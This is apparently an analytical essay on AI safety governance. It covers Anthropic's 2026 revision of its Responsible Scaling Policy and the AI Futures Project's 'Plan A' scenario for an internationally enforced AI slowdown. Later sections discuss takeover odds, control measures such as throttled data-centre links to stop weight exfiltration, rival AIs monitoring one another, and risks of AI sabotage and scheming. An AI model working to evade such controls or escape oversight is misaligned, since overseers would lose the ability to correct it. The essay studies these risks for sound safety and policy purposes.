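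Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not provide the safeguards in time. The first version of its policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

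*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the company widened an exception that its policy had always contained. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 it added a footnote extending this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the same footnote, it said that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

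Anthropic had made its pledge depend on competitors 16 months before dropping it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. But it moved stronger safeguards to its recommendations for the industry, including security at roughly SL4, the level Hobbhahn considered the minimum.

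The company still promised to delay in certain situations, which an appendix sets out.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can show that they are careful | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
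| A close competitor is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause | No promise to delay |

The promises in the last column apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, leading research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic no longer promised any delay for weaker models. For those, it did promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying.

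Even the promise for a company with a clear lead is limited, because waiting uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to make its safety argument. If its competitors keep going and it considers a two-month lead too short to be significant, it has to wait four months and can then proceed without finishing the argument. This resembles Greenblatt's Plan C.

A promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice when a competitor is careless, and the new policy contains no such promise for that situation. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it could have paused without any policy.

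### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough that it wanted to prepare for it, so it withdrew the pledge before the pledge had ever forced it to fall behind.

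In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. It had expected clear evidence of danger to persuade governments and competitors, but its tests gave ambiguous results. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND, for example, had said that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Firstpost reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

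The old pledge also gave the company a bad incentive, as Williams and Freund described. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means paying for very expensive safeguards or stopping work, people at the company have a reason to decide that it hasn't.

The political climate was worse than Anthropic had hoped, but the company had known about the problem of careless competitors from the beginning. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 after joining Anthropic, had earlier written a report recommending commitments of this kind. He warned there that responsible companies might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, and he suggested escape clauses for that reason. The evidence suggests that the plan changed more because it bound nobody than because circumstances changed unexpectedly. Anthropic's board could approve a change to the policy after consulting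 the trust that helps oversee the company, and nobody outside had to agree.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to favor the change after first reacting negatively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

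That is a reasonable choice if their doubts were correct, but as they acknowledged, a pause by a leading company would have been a credible sign that it thought the risk was serious, and might have moved governments to act. Even a pledge that Anthropic was likely to break would have made it embarrassing to go ahead. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would probably attract less attention.

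They also thought that Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. If only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign for strong regulation, and they thought its efforts fell short. They suggested easy promises it could still have made alone, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals, or getting board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability.

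### The levels that worked and the ones that blurred

The old policy did affect Anthropic's actions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built increasingly accurate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for relevant models in May 2025 and said the cost had been reasonable. It also said that the policy, by making safeguards a condition of launching a model, had helped a large, growing organisation take them seriously.

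Other companies copied the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had one by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks when they began requiring developers to publish their own.

The policy was less useful for finding out how dangerous a model was. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

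Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. This followed its plan, but the tests that were supposed to persuade everyone else were inconclusive. The 2024 plan also depended on persuasive tests, since the field had invested in testing partly to build political support for a pause. Pausing only when the danger is clear requires a way to show that it is, and an inconclusive test will not persuade a competitor or a senator who would rather not stop.

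The threshold for automated research had a similar problem. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to present a full case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned behaviour if a model could do all the work of one of its junior researchers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in its policy log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

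Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used this as the test for a higher level. The company also added a category for sabotage and promised regular reports on that risk. But changing a threshold just as a model approaches it, whatever the reasons, makes it harder for outsiders to trust the next one.

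Some dangers never had a formal threshold. The old policy listed cyberattacks only as a subject that Anthropic was still assessing, and version 3.0 dropped the reference. By April, according to *Have we already lost?*, the company was keeping its new Mythos model from the public because people might use it to exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic could hold back a model without a written threshold for that danger, but a reader of its policy in February could not have predicted that it would. Vaintrob had expected plans to miss things in this way, although hacking was already a known danger.

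### Goals in place of promises

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge partly with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic expects it can reach, and the company grades its own progress. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company went ahead with them. These reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Williams and Freund thought the reports were a real improvement, because a model can be dangerous before its release and no other leading developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

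Anthropic soon made progress on the goals in the new documents. By 2 April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security research projects on its list and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It had also finished an internal study of how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal, so this progress is only modest evidence that the goals work.

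Anthropic also kept revising the policy itself, and by July it had reached version 3.4 after four revisions in less than five months. Unlike Hobbhahn, a company has staff whose job is to maintain such a document. The drawback of frequent revisions is that outsiders have to keep checking what the company currently promises.

Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only when it covered a highly capable model and the company had removed a significant amount from the public version. At the end of April, version 3.2 let Anthropic's oversight trust request such reviews and gave it a say in who conducts them. This is a better check, though the trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

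### Who had relied on the pledge

The most bitter argument was about what people had believed about the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the day of the change, Karnofsky said he expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that people could easily have got the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

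One critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. When he had asked them about the complaint that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they had answered that the earlier promise was vague, but that this policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. He did, however, find Karnofsky's own statements clear and consistent.

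Another critic in the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that people had chosen careers on the strength of the promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples anyone had given of who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. He could not remember coming across a case himself. (One reader was astonished that nobody else in the discussion had brought up his family's financial stake in the company.)

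The testimony is good evidence that the pledge reassured some people more than its wording justified. Williams and Freund agreed that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had decided no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

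It is much harder to show that these people would otherwise have done something useful. The critic who had the dozen conversations thought they might have. He recalled that around 2023 the field had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the computing power used to train models, and developing tests and conditional promises, and that it mostly chose the second. He guessed that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had moved into plans of that kind.

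Others disputed this. One pointed to all the work on understanding and reducing misalignment that had continued at places such as Redwood Research, and said that METR and Apollo Research had changed direction at least a year earlier. A METR employee said that only two or three of its staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. The critic replied with 14 names he recognised from the field, but the METR employee argued that most of them had been students, grantmakers or policy people, or had worked on something else. Informed people therefore disagreed about how much other safety work the plan had displaced, even at one small organisation.

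Karnofsky agreed that political support for slowing AI down had been far weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for the policy now looked untenable. But he had also seen almost no support for an immediate slowdown, and thought the evidence counted even more heavily against the people who had wanted one. The critic replied that he had never expected much support, and that things had gone about as he had expected in 2023, or slightly better.

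One participant who had disagreed with the critic in 2023 now said the critic's view of these policies had held up better. Another, who had defended the policy from the start, said it had always depended on governments turning the promises into law. Because that now seemed extremely unlikely, the participant said, version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

Showing that the pledge did harm by reassuring people would require finding an official who dropped a stricter law, or a campaigner who stopped campaigning, because of it. Nobody in the discussion named one. The laws that passed are ambiguous evidence. They built on the companies' frameworks, so the frameworks helped produce some regulation. But according to Anthropic's own summary, the laws require developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which is much less than requiring anyone to stop.

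## Plan A: a detailed plan by the AI Futures Project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments make every developer stop, first in 2029 and again in 2035. The plan describes year by year how this could happen and how it could delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The group presented it as a recommendation, not a prediction, but thought it plausible enough to aim for.

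Plan A's six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had already used the name "Plan A" for the best of his own cases. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the plan, Larsen started the project and had the final say, Kokotajlo wrote much of the story, Dean worked on verification and economics, Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Lifland managed the project and compared the plan with the alternatives. The plan is 90 pages long and has more than a dozen supplements.

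The plan took most of the team's time for a year, plus months of work by staff at Lightcone. If five people each spent two-thirds of an 1,800-hour working year on it, the total was 6,000 hours, more than three times the rough estimate for all of Gebauer's contest.

### From 2027 to 2040

The story at first roughly follows *AI 2027*, but with events three years later. Each of the main events after that, most of which Hamamoto summarises, requires somebody to make a difficult decision.

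| Year | What happens in the story | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the US election | Voters have to elect a president who will act |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and most other countries join | Both governments pause all new training and let in each other's inspectors |
| 2030 | Research restarts under shared rules | Governments make companies publish nearly all their research |
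| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50 per cent in one year | The US government charges for permits to use chips and robots, and gives most of the money to American adults |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field | Governments stop it from becoming any more capable |
| 2040 | Researchers can align the best AI systems | Regulators let work on superintelligence resume, and people give AI more power than they could take back |

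The United States and China don't trust each other in the story, so the deal relies on counting chips. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make and which fill buildings visible from space. In the first year, the large owners and suppliers publish what they have bought and sold, and inspectors check it. Sellers can't trace about 1 per cent of the chips. Investigators use satellite images to find half of those, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Companies can keep running their existing models during the pause, but each side fits devices to the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new one.

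When research restarts, companies have to make their algorithms public, though not the weights of their models. This lets outsiders warn about dangerous training methods, and it discourages companies from looking for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. Progress then comes mostly from adding chips, which Plan A favours because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

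The plan also has an unusual safeguard in case the deal collapses. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips are within reach of the other's military. If either country tried to seize the other's chips, the owner would destroy them. A country that broke the deal would therefore lose much of the computing power it wanted to use.

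Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed a little to Plan A, gave the reasons against waiting much longer in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades. Somebody might also use hidden chips to build a dangerous system, which the Plan A team thought would take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training might eventually need no more than a university's computers, which inspectors could not track.

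The main alternative to Plan A is an indefinite halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Hamamoto reports that the group is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better. But the group expects a halt to collapse within about a decade and the race to resume with less alignment research done. Someone who thinks a halt would last, or that alignment is too hard to solve by 2040, has good reason to prefer Plan S.

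They were much more confident that Plan A beats the other alternatives. Lifland estimated how each would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029, and five authors gave odds that it would happen.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down by international agreement | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
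| C+: buy time with domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: let the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland had little confidence in the exact figures. Taken at face value, they imply that moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by about a third of a point. Nobody knows whether publishing a plan can move even a tenth of a point from Plan D to Plan A.

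The authors also disagreed about the risk of a takeover under Plan C. Greenblatt put it at about 20 per cent, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70. They still recommended the same plan, which suggests that people can plan together without first agreeing on how hard alignment is.

### Why they published it anyway

The AI Futures Project thought that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and wanted to apply it to its own proposal first. The test is stricter than writing assumptions down, which Bensinger argues for, because a story also needs dates and people who have reasons for what they do.

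The test did reveal gaps. The day after publication, AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* listed problems the team had not solved. A short recommendation to "limit robots and persuasion" would have hidden two of them. First, the plan limits how fast countries can add chips and robots. Regulators can compare chips by calculations per second, but the team knew of no similar measure for robots. Second, the plan limits how persuasive AI may be, but nobody had worked out how to distinguish an AI that helps people learn from one that persuades them it is right.

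Plan A's writers also learned from writing it. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of them listed conclusions that would have surprised them a year earlier, before they started. One was that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much safety work people do during it and how much performance they can give up for safety.

The reason Alexander remembered best came from Kokotajlo, who told him the plan was supposed to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules to beat China, voters can ask whether the proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good as Plan A's, and demand something better if it wouldn't.

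Comparing other proposals with Plan A is a good use for it even if nobody adopts it, but the comparison can be unfair. In Plan A's story, America makes only good decisions, whereas a real proposal has to get through Congress. A data centre ban might look worse than a perfectly executed Plan A but better than a badly executed one. To compare the two fairly, voters would need to assume that the same government carries out both.

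Astral Codex Ten also cited Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future. On this argument, odds of 3 to 15 per cent are no reason to delay writing a plan, because there may not be a year left to write one once the odds improve.

### Governments that keep choosing well

Alexander himself called Plan A a "wish list". He explained that the team assumed America would act wisely but had other countries behave as they normally would, including cheating when it benefits them. This partly answers the objection, because the team still had to explain why China would agree. It argues that China shares many of America's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

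One reader replied that the team had confused China with its leaders. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it might reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would have to sign it. Another participant answered that losing the race to superintelligence would put these leaders in more danger of losing power or even being killed. That would give them a reason to sign only if they believed superintelligence was coming, and the same participant thought they still saw AI as just another important technology. The AI Futures Project admitted that it knew much more about AI than about politics, and asked for research on how the Chinese Communist Party would see such a deal.

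The American side is harder to defend because it needs more than one good decision in 2029. A critic in the discussion that AI Futures Project opened imagined an ordinary year under the plan. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a method for making its model more pleasant to use, and academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about how ocean data centres affect fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Signs of scheming then rise slightly, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other leaders over a test score. The critic doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

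Publishing all research was supposed to help with this by making new algorithms less profitable. But according to another participant, Dean accepted in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators. That makes the critic's story more worrying, because the plan needs those regulators to perform well for about ten years.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes a related criticism. It praises the inspections as unusually rigorous but argues that the weak point is the conduct of the people in charge. An inspector can prove that a country is cheating, but its rivals still have to respond.

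### Too many chips

Tom Davidson, whose criticism AI Futures Project discussed in its follow-up, thought the plan would pile up "dry tinder", because countries would keep building data centres but would not be allowed to use them to race towards superintelligence. If the rules broke down, countries could redirect all the chips in those data centres at once, and the race might go faster than it would without a deal.

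The team accepted that someone could write a version that limits chips instead of algorithms, and thought it might be easier to enforce. A Lightcone employee who had worked on Plan A for months considered it the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, but not the best they had seen. The critic who told the story about the regulator went further and proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The critic expected that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate another.

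One Plan A author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips, tiny when everyone else has billions, would be a large share of the total if everyone else had destroyed theirs. The critic expected spies to find such a project and other countries to bomb it.

Part of this disagreement is about how much a cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, which researchers could estimate better. The team's best guess was that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. Limiting chips is a much more attractive policy if the true figure is near 8 than if it is near 3.5.

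### If AI progress slows

Plan A is least useful if it is wrong about how powerful AI will become. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if AI turned out to be a normal technology, one that spreads slowly and changes the world as electricity did. The best preparations for that might be quite different, and a slowdown could delay useful inventions for no reason. Alexander had written that if AI produces only a few impressive gadgets in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

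That overlooks the possibility that a government could sign the deal before it found out. But it probably would not sign without strong evidence of danger, and in the story it acts only after several alarming incidents. If progress slowed first, most likely nobody would carry out the plan, so it would do little damage and give little guidance.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whose criticism Hamamoto summarises, seriously doubted that economic growth of 50 per cent in one year was realistic, since even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The AI Futures Project has conceded that its team aren't economists and that its economic model is "relatively scrappy", and it has changed some of the model's results. Alexander's July article gives the yearly payment to each American as $1.6 million by 2035, while by October the plan gave about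 $1 million.

One of the authors had argued that if companies are close to automating AI research, they are probably also close to robots that can build factories. A reader who had worked in factories disagreed, arguing that even folding sheet metal is very hard for a machine to learn and that companies need years to get permits and materials. If the reader is right, the payments to citizens would come much later, but governments might still need the deal, since software alone could produce a dangerous system.

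### What the planners left to alignment researchers

Alignment researchers did little of this work. Before joining the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, and Larsen founded an organisation that campaigned for AI safety policy. The group describes Lifland as a specialist in forecasting AI capabilities. Greenblatt is an exception, since he works at Redwood Research, which does technical safety work. The work therefore mostly used money that the group's funders, mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor, could have spent on something else.

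Vaintrob had accepted planning about governments and the general course of AI, but objected to it mainly for alignment. Plan A is most detailed on the subjects he considered suitable. It specifies which companies must declare their chips but says much less about how to align a superintelligence. It would mostly give alignment researchers more time and resources. Lifland estimated that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D.

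Researchers would still have to develop the methods the plan depends on. Until 2035, it relies on control, which means using AI as capable as the best human experts without letting it escape or do serious harm. Astral Codex Ten describes some of the precautions, such as making a data centre's connection so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and having AI systems from rival companies monitor one another. But the AI systems must also do honest alignment research before anyone has properly aligned them, and people must be able to tell whether that research is honest.

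One reader could not take seriously the idea that people would still be in charge after ten years with millions of human-level AI systems. An author replied that the reader must doubt either that control can work on AI systems up to the level of top experts or that researchers could then solve alignment within a couple of years. If control fails earlier, the pause has to start at a lower capability level, and it has to last longer if alignment takes more time. The plan can therefore survive a mistake about either, provided someone notices it in time, which is a job for alignment researchers.

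Another reader could not find any explanation of how the story's superintelligent systems had become good at philosophy. In the story, these systems help settle hard moral questions about the distant future, such as what counts as torture. One author agreed that making systems good at philosophy might be very difficult and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The main discussion of it is in the plan's alignment supplement, which assumes the much shorter lead time of Plan C.

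*Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, describes similar caution about the last step. The story suggests that handing control to AI in 2040 goes well, but it avoids calling the decision wise. Only better evidence about alignment could justify the handover, and work on treaties won't produce that evidence.

Plan A largely answers the complaint about researchers' time. It shows that other people can do most of the planning, and an alignment researcher can check the relevant supplement in far less time than it would take to write a plan. But alignment researchers still need to be involved to some extent. The planners spent most of their time for a year on Plan A and knew that AI might not become good at philosophy by default, yet they left that problem largely open.

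### What happened after publication

The team wanted to reach American policymakers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the launch and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. There seems to be no similar report of a senior official reading Plan A, and no government or company appears to have adopted it by December 2026. One forum reader doubted that such a strange document would ever persuade politicians. The team had the same worry and moved its account of how people might divide up the galaxies out of the main text. In September it added a one-page summary for policymakers.

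They had also reconsidered the order of the steps in August, suggesting that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement later. One option was to let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. This would avoid having to persuade China first, though the team considered these proposals less polished than Plan A.

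On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Hamamoto reports that he asked for much more openness from AI companies and for them to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from around half to something like 10 per cent. The first request is close to Plan A's early steps, and neither request requires a treaty. But *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), an account of the hearing, mostly covers a senator who wants to make developers pay for harm and another witness who called for disclosure. It mentions neither Kokotajlo nor Plan A, and the senators agreed on no next steps. Five days later, Kokotajlo again called for openness and a slower pace, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

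Some people outside government show signs of using Plan A. An employee of Tinfoil, a company that makes verification software, wrote under the follow-up post that the company was excited to work on the plan's verification problems and support others who did. Alexander had recently recommended grants to organisations developing that technology, though he might have done so without the plan. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Their proposal resembles Plan A, which was published less than three weeks earlier, but nobody has shown that the plan led to the letter.

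Plan A's schedule has become outdated faster than its reasoning. In the plan, the president doesn't propose the deal until 2029, but in November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the intelligence explosion up to 2027.
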